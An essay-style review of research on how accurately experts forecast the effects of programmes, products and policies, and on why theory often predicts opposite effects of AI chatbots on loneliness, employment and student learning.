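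Experts may hold on to their expectations because they are more invested in the idea. More charitably, they may have assumed that the researchers had fixed whatever went wrong in the pilot, which does sometimes happen. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. It also covers only one trial, and experts differed from others in their forecasts of how many people would take part, not in their forecasts of the programme's effect. I would treat it as a warning that experts can dismiss a disappointing pilot, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

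### Missing the direction

Most of the forecasters so far expected a benefit, and the experiments found a smaller one or none. In a study of lost wallets, most people got the direction of the effect wrong. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and other institutions in 40 countries, claiming to have found them on the street. Some wallets held no money and others held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether the employee who took the wallet contacted its owner.

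People were more likely to report a wallet if it contained money. They reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested a larger sum, $94.15. Reporting rates across these three countries were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

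Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results. On average, the economists expected people to report 69% of wallets with no money, 69% with $13.45 and 66% with $94.15. Only 29% correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money, while 49% predicted that it would fall. Among those who predicted a rise or a fall, about 37% were right, which is worse than chance. A sample of 299 non-experts did even worse, with 18% predicting a rise and 64% a fall.

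Noise can't explain this, because the increases were large, appeared almost everywhere and got bigger with the larger sum. Cohn and colleagues also checked less flattering explanations. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money, so people were not returning the wallet and keeping the cash. Security cameras made no meaningful difference, and people did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

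The best explanation is that forecasters recognized that more money makes keeping a wallet more tempting, but overlooked that it also makes keeping it feel more like theft. When Cohn and colleagues surveyed people in the three countries, respondents said that failing to return a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. This evidence is weaker than the experiment itself, because people don't always do what they say in surveys. It fits the results, though, and the non-experts' answers to further questions suggest that they gave this feeling little weight.

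This error is the most worrying for someone assessing a chatbot, because neither shrinking the forecasts nor asking more experts will correct it. The wallet study doesn't show how common the error is. That study is famous partly because its result was surprising, so its 29% is no guide to how well economists do on ordinary questions.

### What product teams get wrong

Before changing a website or app for everyone, many technology companies run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Employees usually build a change because they expect it to help, so each test also checks that expectation.

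Teams that expect their changes to bring an improvement are often wrong. Ron Kohavi, then at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School reported in 2017 that about a third of Microsoft's experiments had positive results, a third neutral and a third negative. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% were positive. If we exclude Microsoft's neutral results, a team that always predicted an improvement would have been right about half the time. The same prediction would be right far more often for the social programmes described earlier, where most effects are positive.

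Changes that designers expect to improve a product often have neutral or negative results in experiments. One reason is that the easy improvements to a mature product have already been made, and the remaining plausible ideas have small effects in either direction. Another is that designers know what a feature is for and can't easily see it as a hurried user does. Noise explains some of the neutral results, since a test may be too small to detect a slight improvement. It doesn't explain the negative results well, because they would be rare if nearly every change helped.

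Companies' tests of changes to their digital products may be the closest thing we have to a base rate for how often updates to AI models help. The companies are similar to AI developers, and they too are changing a product that people already use because they believe the change is an improvement. The tests suggest that a developer's confidence in an update is weak evidence that it will help, at least until someone has tested it on users.

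The comparison with A/B tests is weaker for a major new model. A typical A/B test concerns one feature, while a new model can change how people do many tasks, and its effects may be much larger. Companies also usually test for things they can count within days or weeks, such as clicks, purchases or time spent in the app, rather than social effects. Suppose an update to a companion chatbot makes people talk to it for an extra twenty minutes a day. The product team may record a success, but the test result would be the same whether those minutes replaced time spent scrolling alone or time with friends.

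## How well have policy outcomes and social change been predicted?

Forecasts about whole societies are much harder to check than forecasts of A/B test results, because the outcome may take years to arrive and people rarely state the forecasts precisely enough to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for old long-range forecasts and found that few stated a confidence level and most couldn't be compared with a simple baseline.

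### Political experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began one of the first large attempts to measure the accuracy of expert forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on more than 80,000 forecasts that Tetlock collected from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead.

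In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists struggled to predict better than experts from other fields, or better than someone who assumed that leaders, policies and economic indicators would change about as often as they had in the past. Many people remember the book for showing that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) disputes that reading.

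Later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, the research wing of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the scoring rule, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. One group, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world and put the most accurate into teams of "superforecasters", who did even better.

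These were mostly short-range questions with clear answers, so the superforecasters may not do as well on the slow, vaguely defined effects that interest an AI regulator. People are also often too sure that such generalists beat specialists. Leech and Yagudin reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and believe that some people forecast much better than most, but they think it is unclear whether these people outperform experts.

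Tetlock had also asked a few experts in 1988 and 1997 to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 their answers could be scored. The questions were about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, so forecasts about less stable subjects, such as the effects of a new technology, would probably be less accurate.

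People also tend to underestimate how fast annual risks add up over long periods. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. A 2% annual risk therefore becomes about 18% over ten years. Someone could judge the danger in a model's first year correctly and still greatly underestimate the danger over its first decade.

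### Forecasting twelve American trends

In two tournaments during the COVID-19 pandemic, social scientists predicted how wellbeing, politics and prejudice would change in the United States. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results. In the first tournament, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams, including some from the first, forecast the last six of those months.

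Teams could choose which of twelve trends to forecast. Three were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which the organisers estimated from Twitter posts. Another three were support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation. The other six measured explicit and implicit bias against Asian Americans, against African Americans, and about women and careers. Every team received more than three years of monthly data for each trend. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public saw the same data and also made forecasts.

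The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with those from three methods that require no knowledge of society. One predicts the historical average, another continues from the latest figure with random changes like those in the past (a random walk), and the third extends a straight line through earlier data.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
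| Trends where scientists beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Trends where scientists beat the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Trends where scientists beat the public | 4 of 12 | No public sample |

In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods only when predicting explicit bias about women and careers. In the second, all five of their wins were also on measures of racial or gender bias, and their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight-line forecast.

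Beating all three simple methods is a demanding test, since nobody knows beforehand which will do best. In the second tournament, the simple methods' errors were on average about 1.4 times as large as the scientists'. The Forecasting Collaborative calls this difference small, which seems a little harsh. But the scientists had no such advantage on any of the three political trends, which are among the things people most want to know about before a powerful AI model is released.

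The scientists' overall accuracy in the first tournament did not differ significantly from the public's. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender bias, though the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

In the first tournament, errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, even though the later months were further ahead. Many trends moved sharply early in the pandemic and then drifted back towards their old levels, whereas the teams had mostly assumed that trends would stay near the latest figures. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the same six months twice, and their error was about 22% lower the second time, when they had an extra half-year of data. These teams had also seen how their first forecasts turned out, but they did no better than newcomers, so the new data seem to have mattered more than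 the chance to learn from mistakes.

About 40% of the forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate, and in the first tournament they were the only ones significantly better than the public's. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones, and taking account of the pandemic's likely course did not significantly improve accuracy. Teams did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

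This result shows a slightly larger benefit from expertise than the trial forecasts, where DellaVigna and Vivalt found no benefit from expertise in a field. But the benefit was still tiny. Everything the Forecasting Collaborative measured about teams and their methods, apart from which trend they were forecasting, explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. A government that picked its experts by these criteria should expect only slightly better forecasts.

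### The pandemic's social effects

Psychologists also made predictions in the press. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) examines 719 statements about the pandemic that 213 psychologists made in newspapers and magazines in spring 2020. More than a quarter of the statements were predictions, and a similar share concerned subjects outside the speaker's field. Nearly half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications given referred to research.

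Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, how American society would change. They mainly scored whether the scientists got the direction of change right, which few studies have tested directly for society-wide change. After six months, the scientists were right 50.5% of the time across ten outcomes, about the same as chance. After a year, they were right 35% of the time on the five outcomes that still had good data. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well.

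The 50.5% figure is less precise than it looks, because the hundreds of participants all answered the same ten questions, and their accuracy ranged from 13% on life satisfaction to 89% on depression. If we treat the ten outcomes as a random sample of possible questions, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy runs from roughly 32% to 66%. Psychologists may therefore have some skill, but the study makes it hard to believe that they are right 80% of the time.

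The accuracy of a forecast can depend on when the outcome is measured. Most of the scientists correctly predicted that depression would be higher after six months, but only 9% got the direction of change over a year right. Accuracy can also depend on the starting point. Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from April or early May 2020, when the pandemic had already disrupted people's lives. Loneliness could therefore fall over the next six months and still be higher than it would have been without the pandemic, so a scientist who was right about the pandemic's effect could get the question wrong.

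Unforeseeable events can't fully explain why scientists predicted social change during the pandemic poorly. In autumn 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked new groups of scientists and members of the public what had changed over the previous six months. The scientists were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than those who had tried to predict the changes, and they tended to be wrong about the same things. It seems that experts often can't tell which way a society has changed until someone measures it, which is worrying if we rely on them to notice the harms of an AI model after its release.

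Another possibility is that the experts' warnings led governments to prevent the damage. Hutcherson and colleagues doubt this, because people looking back should then have seen that things turned out better than feared, but their judgments were instead more extreme.

Both scientists and the public generally expected worse outcomes than occurred. Forecasts of trials erred in the opposite direction, towards optimism, but the two errors may share a cause. People asked to predict the effects of a text message or a pandemic may focus on it and give too little weight to everything else that shapes behaviour. If so, we should expect an AI company to overestimate its model's benefits and a worried critic to overestimate its harms.

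The public expected psychologists to predict social change well. In March 2021, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans to rate how well ten groups would predict changes in things like depression, loneliness and violence. Psychological scientists ranked second, behind public health scientists and ahead of doctors, epidemiologists and economists, while politicians ranked below the average American. The scientists were less confident in their own predictions than laypeople were in theirs, though people who read those predictions in a newspaper may not find this out.

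### Checking official assessments

Government assessments should be more accurate than quick survey answers, since analysts can spend months on a single decision. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 environmental predictions about 28 British projects. The researchers could test only 488 (56%) of the predictions, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate.

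That is a good score, but it leaves out the nearly half of predictions that were untested. Overall accuracy would be 44% if all of those were wrong and 88% if all were right. The audit also covered only projects that had received planning permission. When officials refuse a project because they expect it to do serious damage, nobody finds out whether they were right, and the same will be true of any AI model that a regulator blocks.

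An Australian audit published by R.C. Buckley in 1991 was less favourable. It reviewed 181 environmental impact statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. The British and Australian figures may not be comparable, because auditors can differ over how close a prediction must be to count as accurate. Follow-up measurements are also often missing in this field. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) found that scientists usually had to predict a development's effects on aquatic life without testing afterwards whether they were right.

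Agencies have overestimated the costs of regulations more often than they have underestimated them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared agencies' estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what the rules cost. The estimated total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

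The two main federal agencies often estimated the cost of each unit of pollution reduction about right, and when they were wrong, their estimates were too low about as often as too high. Their estimates of total cost were often too high because they had misjudged how much a rule would achieve. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, and half of them ignore the rule. The total cost is $10 million instead of $20 million, but only because half the expected filters were never installed. Cutting every official estimate, as one might with forecasts of trials, would therefore be the wrong correction.

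By contrast, agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, apparently in part because firms found cheaper ways to comply than expected. In an example from an earlier version of the study (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), analysts assumed that equipment for cleaning power-station smoke would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but it typically removed about 95%.

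Researchers sometimes summarise such evidence by averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost, which can make balanced errors look like a bias. An agency that predicts double the true cost for half its rules, and half the true cost for the others, has an average ratio of 1.25. Harrington and colleagues avoided this problem by counting overestimates and underestimates, but their rules were not a representative sample. In the 1999 version, eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington's team had asked more than 50 experts for cases. Several experts thought there was detailed evidence on a particular rule's costs, but the team looked for it and found none.

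Two decades later, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of the actual costs of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has urged agencies to re-examine existing rules, but Fraas and colleagues note that agencies still rarely redo the original comparison of costs and benefits.

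These audits are also a weak test of whether assessors can predict if a policy will help or harm. Requiring factories to fit filters will almost certainly cost them money, so analysts mainly have to judge how much. There are exceptions, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on the pesticide dinoseb, which saved money overall because the agency then let farmers use another chemical instead.

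### Predicting effects years ahead

Long randomised trials let researchers study long-range forecasts while keeping a control group. The economist David Rhys Bernard describes one such study in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. In the study, 511 people made nearly 26,000 forecasts of what the results of seven trials would be five to ten years after the trials began. They could see early results, typically from about the second year, but the later results were not yet public.

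Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than the public. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on a score that rewards people for giving the right range of likely effects, but their best single guesses were no closer to the results. Their advantage came from judging their uncertainty better, though they too were overconfident. Neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Bernard also gave some randomly chosen participants extra information about the programme, the local setting or good forecasting practice, and found no evidence that it improved their accuracy.

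The study covered only seven trials, and Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted. Still, the participants had a large advantage over someone assessing an unreleased model, because they already knew the short-run effect on the people in each trial. An AI developer might have that kind of information only after a year or two of limited release.

### Why a society is harder to predict than a trial

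A national trend combines a technology's effect with other influences, most of which a trial's control group would filter out. A forecaster can therefore know the technology's effect exactly and still predict the trend poorly. Suppose that new technologies typically raise or lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points within a year, that everything else typically moves it by one point, and that the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. Forecasts based only on exact knowledge of each technology's effect would have a correlation of just 0.29 with the total change in unemployment, and would get its direction right about 59% of the time. Over four years, the other influences might typically add up to two points. If the technology's effect had not grown too, the forecasts would then get the direction right about 55% of the time.

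The poor results on social trends are therefore weaker evidence that experts don't understand causes than they first appear. Some of the scientists may have understood the pandemic's effects quite well, but the same calculation means that we would struggle to use their records to tell them apart from people who understood nothing.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't settle whether a prediction was right, either. Harrington and colleagues point out that even researchers studying what a regulation actually cost have to guess what would have happened without it. Luck also affects the scores. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the 25-year forecasts, the specialists' advantage grew if they supposed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if they supposed that there had been a nuclear war.

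People also respond to a policy in ways that the assessment leaves out. In the 1970s, American regulators set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, expecting that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers took steps to protect their herds, and only three cows had to be killed. Adaptation can also defeat a rule's purpose. Regulators expected factories to meet a limit on workers' exposure to lead by cleaning the air, but firms mostly handed out protective gear, and years later the air still contained extremely high levels of lead. A short trial can miss both kinds of response because people need time to work out how to adapt.

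Forecasts can also miss changes that have nothing to do with the policy. Estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. In the social science tournaments, teams overestimated bias against African Americans. The Forecasting Collaborative tentatively suggests that the movement after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 changed attitudes in a way that did not show in earlier data.

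Most theories in psychology are about individuals and small groups, and the Forecasting Collaborative suspects that many don't apply to whole societies. For example, a psychologist may know that isolation tends to make a person lonely, but not whether millions of people in lockdown will phone their relatives more often.

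## Why does theory so often predict effects of opposite sign?

A psychologist may know that a warm, attentive chatbot comforts people and that evenings spent with it leave less time for friends. These are opposing channels, ways in which one cause pushes the same outcome in opposite directions. Theory often gives the sign of each channel's effect, but the sign of the total effect depends on which channel is stronger.

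Even good evidence about each channel can leave the direction of the net effect unclear. Suppose researchers estimate that the comfort a chatbot provides reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD and that lost human contact increases it by 0.08 SD, each with an independent standard error of 0.03. They can be more than 99% sure of the direction of each effect. But the net reduction is 0.02 SD with a standard error of about 0.042, so the chance that the chatbot reduces loneliness overall is only 68%. Halving both standard errors, which takes about four times as many participants, raises that chance to 83%.

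### Twenty per cent more output per worker

Employment is a convenient example because the two channels fit into one short formula. Suppose an AI model lets translators produce 20% more words a day and the price of translation falls in proportion, to 1/1.2 of its old level. The same amount of work now needs fewer translators, but customers order more because it is cheaper. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, customers buy 1.2^e times as many words. Each translator produces 1.2 times as many, so employment changes by a factor of:

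1.2^e / 1.2 = 1.2^(e − 1)

Employment falls by about 9% if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by about 10% if e is 1.5.

The size of the productivity gain doesn't affect whether jobs increase or decrease. With a gain of 50% instead of 20%, the fall would be 18% and the rise 22%, but e would still have to exceed 1 for jobs to increase. A developer who knew exactly how much faster a model makes translators could not predict from that alone whether it will create or destroy translation jobs.

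The formula assumes that translators' wages and hours don't change, that their pay is the only cost, that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, and that nothing else shifts demand. Relaxing these assumptions can reverse the result. If firms keep the saving as profit, the price and sales stay the same, and employment falls by 17% whatever the elasticity. If wages are half the cost of a translation and the other costs per word don't change, the price falls by about 8%. Employment then falls by 5% even when e is 1.5, and e must be about 2.1 to keep employment from falling. The formula also leaves out the possibility that customers may stop hiring translators and use the model themselves.

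Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a more general framework in which firms assign each task to people or to machines. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* illustrates it with a shirt maker, whose tasks include design, knitting, accounting and sales. When machines take over the knitting, the displacement effect reduces the demand for workers. The productivity effect increases it, because cheaper shirts sell better and people still do the remaining tasks. In the translation example, dividing by 1.2 corresponds to the displacement effect and multiplying by 1.2^e to the productivity effect. The match is loose, since the AI there speeds up workers instead of taking a task from them.

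A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. If a firm replaces its knitters with a machine that is 1% cheaper than they are, the knitters lose their work just as they would to a machine that is 90% cheaper, but the price of shirts barely falls, so sales barely rise.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also include a third effect, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage, which always raises the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They could infer this afterwards from industry data, but a forecaster at the start of those decades would have had to guess how quickly jobs nobody had yet imagined would appear.

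### Telephones, the internet and violent films

Forecasters faced the same difficulty long before AI. Prusak (2013), in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, recalls Ithiel de Sola Pool's book about the hopes and predictions people had for the telephone in the early twentieth century. That book, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), describes effects that ran in opposite directions. The telephone made skyscrapers more practical, because offices no longer needed messengers and lifts to carry every message. It also helped firms and families move to the suburbs by letting them stay in touch from a distance. Someone in 1900 could have foreseen both effects without knowing whether city centres would become more or less crowded.

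Early research on the internet and loneliness is closer to the questions AI developers face. In *Internet Paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. People who used the internet more tended to talk less with their families, lose touch with more of their social circle, and become lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet heavily for communication, which is generally good for people.

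*Internet Paradox Revisited*, the same group's 2002 follow-up, reports that the negative effects had faded after three years among 208 of the original participants. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television, internet use generally went with better communication, more social involvement and higher wellbeing. Extraverts and people with more social support did better, while introverts and those with less support did worse.

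Neither study assigned internet use at random, so some of these links may not be causal. But if they are, the direction of the effect depended on who was using the internet and when. The first participants may have learned to use it better. More of their friends and relatives were also online by the end of the 1990s, so their time online was more likely to involve contact with people they knew. Even if the 1998 result was right at the time, a forecaster who treated it as settled would have been wrong within about three years.

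Popular violent films reduced violent crime on the nights they were shown, even though good experiments suggested they would increase it. In the laboratory, violent media make people more aggressive in the short run. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared the number of assaults on days when violent films drew larger and smaller audiences, using American blockbusters from 1995 to 2004. An extra million viewers reduced violent crime by 1.1% to 1.3% between 6pm and midnight, and by even more in the next six hours.

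Violence falls in the evening partly because people sitting in a cinema can't start a fight in a bar. It falls after midnight because violent films attract people who are prone to violence, and many of them would otherwise have spent the evening doing something more dangerous, such as drinking.

The laboratory findings about how the films affect viewers could still be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compared with a quiet evening at home, a violent film causes one extra assault per 100,000 people and a night of drinking causes three. The film then reduces assaults if more than a third of its audience would otherwise have gone drinking and the rest would have stayed home. A laboratory experiment can't measure that share, because the experimenters decide what the control group does.

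### Company, or a substitute for it

Similar arithmetic applies to companion chatbots. Let c be how much an hour with the chatbot relieves loneliness compared with an hour alone, and h how much an hour with other people does. Let s be the share of chatbot time that people would otherwise have spent with others. On average, an hour of use then relieves loneliness by:

c − s × h

The chatbot helps if s, the share of chatbot time that replaces time with people, is smaller than c/h, the value of an hour with the chatbot divided by the value of an hour with a person. For example, if the chatbot's company is half as good as a person's, it helps as long as less than half of the time spent with it replaces time with people.

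Someone who expects chatbots to help can argue that c is large and s is small. Lonely people want more connection than they have, and feeling heard provides some of it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* cites an earlier study in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by phoning them for about ten minutes, a few times a week, for four weeks. A chatbot can do something similar at any hour and at little cost, including for people who have nobody to call. In the paper's own experiments, a companion app relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Participants underestimated how much the app would help.

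The opposite argument is that s is large and tends to grow. Friendships need mutual effort and shared experience, and friends introduce one another to new people. Small requests, such as asking a sister for a recipe, also keep people in touch, and an assistant that answers instantly removes the reason to ask. A dull evening alone may prompt someone to phone a friend. If a chatbot makes enough of those evenings less dull, its user could feel better each night but have fewer friends by the end of the year.

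Trials give different results for c, partly because they compare the chatbot with different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students who received a wellness companion ended up with higher wellbeing than students who didn't. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting another new student, talking to a supportive chatbot, or writing a brief journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

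The result surprised Li's team, who had thought the chatbot might be as helpful as the fellow student (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of human contact because the paired students first met briefly in person and could hope to become friends, though that hope is also one of the things a chatbot can't offer.

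The comfort may also fade with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of these versions still became more attached and felt sadder when conversations ended.

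After a month, people who used the relationship-seeking chatbots had about the same emotional and social health as people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. The margins of error make a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. Anyone who tested the friendlier design for a day would have overestimated its value, and companies often train models on such first impressions. The trial compared designs with one another, so it provides little evidence on whether using any of these chatbots is better than using none.

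A chatbot can also change how much people enjoy human company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed their problems with a chatbot that readily agreed with them became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others. So the agreeable chatbot seems to have reduced h and left s unchanged, a possibility that both arguments above overlook. In a separate experiment, 55% of people chose the agreeable chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, so popularity is a poor guide to the direction of the effect.

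Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring s by having regular ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks. The participants saw more people in person, and their working time did not change detectably. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. If AI had been freeing up time for friends, giving it up should have made participants work longer or socialise less.

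The study's estimate for working time is imprecise, and more of the control group dropped out (26%) than of those who gave up AI for the full two weeks (14%). Everyone had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out the people who value it most. Taking AI away from people who have built habits around it may not simply reverse the effect of giving it to someone new.

The evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it and what kind of topic they discussed. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the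 season could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers didn't control how long people used it, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the benefit of giving up AI was unrelated to how many minutes a day people had been using it, but it was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. If that result holds up, a regulator who limited daily use might do little to prevent the harm.

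Longer studies have so far lacked random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion platform, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and this accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower wellbeing. That fits the replacement theory, although their social lives may already have been getting worse.

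The effect probably also depends on the user. Guingrich and Graziano found no average effect on social health, but participants who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. People who want company may benefit most from a chatbot, but they may also be harmed most if it replaces time with friends.

### Practice with help, exams without

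Theory also predicts opposite effects for AI tutors. Good one-to-one tutoring helps students learn, and a chatbot can keep explaining a step in different ways. But it can also do the work for them. Students remember more when they struggle with a problem themselves, so a chatbot that removes the struggle may improve their homework while teaching them less.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) models two opposite effects of AI on learning. In the model, using AI as a tutor makes an hour of reading and searching more productive, so the student learns more. But a student who delegates an essay to AI can no longer improve it by working on it, so they make less effort and learn less. Access to AI helps the average student only if the first effect is larger.

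In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better than the control group during practice and 17% worse in an exam without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025), in which ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar results from a course on mathematical proof, in which 75 students got access to AI support earlier than 78 others.

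Contractor and Reyes got a more favourable result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this did better on a test taken without it, both immediately afterwards and a week later.

| Trial | Work done with AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
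| Fan and colleagues | Better essays | No detectable difference |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Homework 2.56 points higher | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 SD better | 0.28 SD higher at once, 0.21 SD a week later |

A developer who looked only at the work students did with AI would expect it to help in all four cases. The second column shows one harm, one benefit and two unclear results. The proof course result is slightly more concerning than "no detectable difference" suggests, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6 points worse to 0.7 points better.

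Which column matters more depends on what the students will do later. Someone who will always have AI when writing reports may care most about the quality of the assisted report. A student who needs algebra to follow next year's physics course has to be able to do it without AI.

Some of the difference comes from how the AI tutor is designed. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. This version reduced the harm to exam results, though *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that this does not show a gain over having no AI. The same paper describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which university students learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active class.

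AI tutors have also done well against human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, to within 0.25 SD, on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a small trial with 165 pupils in British schools. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76% with almost no changes, and the pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors. In both trials the AI's job was to teach, so they are a poor guide to what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot on their own.

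But Contractor and Reyes used an ordinary chatbot, so design can't be the whole explanation. How students used it may have mattered more. Most students asked it to explain things, and these students kept their advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them did not. This pattern is uncertain, though, because only 9% of those who used AI, probably about seven students, mainly delegated to it, and they may have differed from the others to begin with.

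The fixed study period may be just as important. Both groups in that experiment spent about the same time learning, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, a student can finish early and leave. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used data from a commercial learning platform for the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. That study had no random assignment, but its students could choose how long to work, which Contractor and Reyes deliberately prevented.

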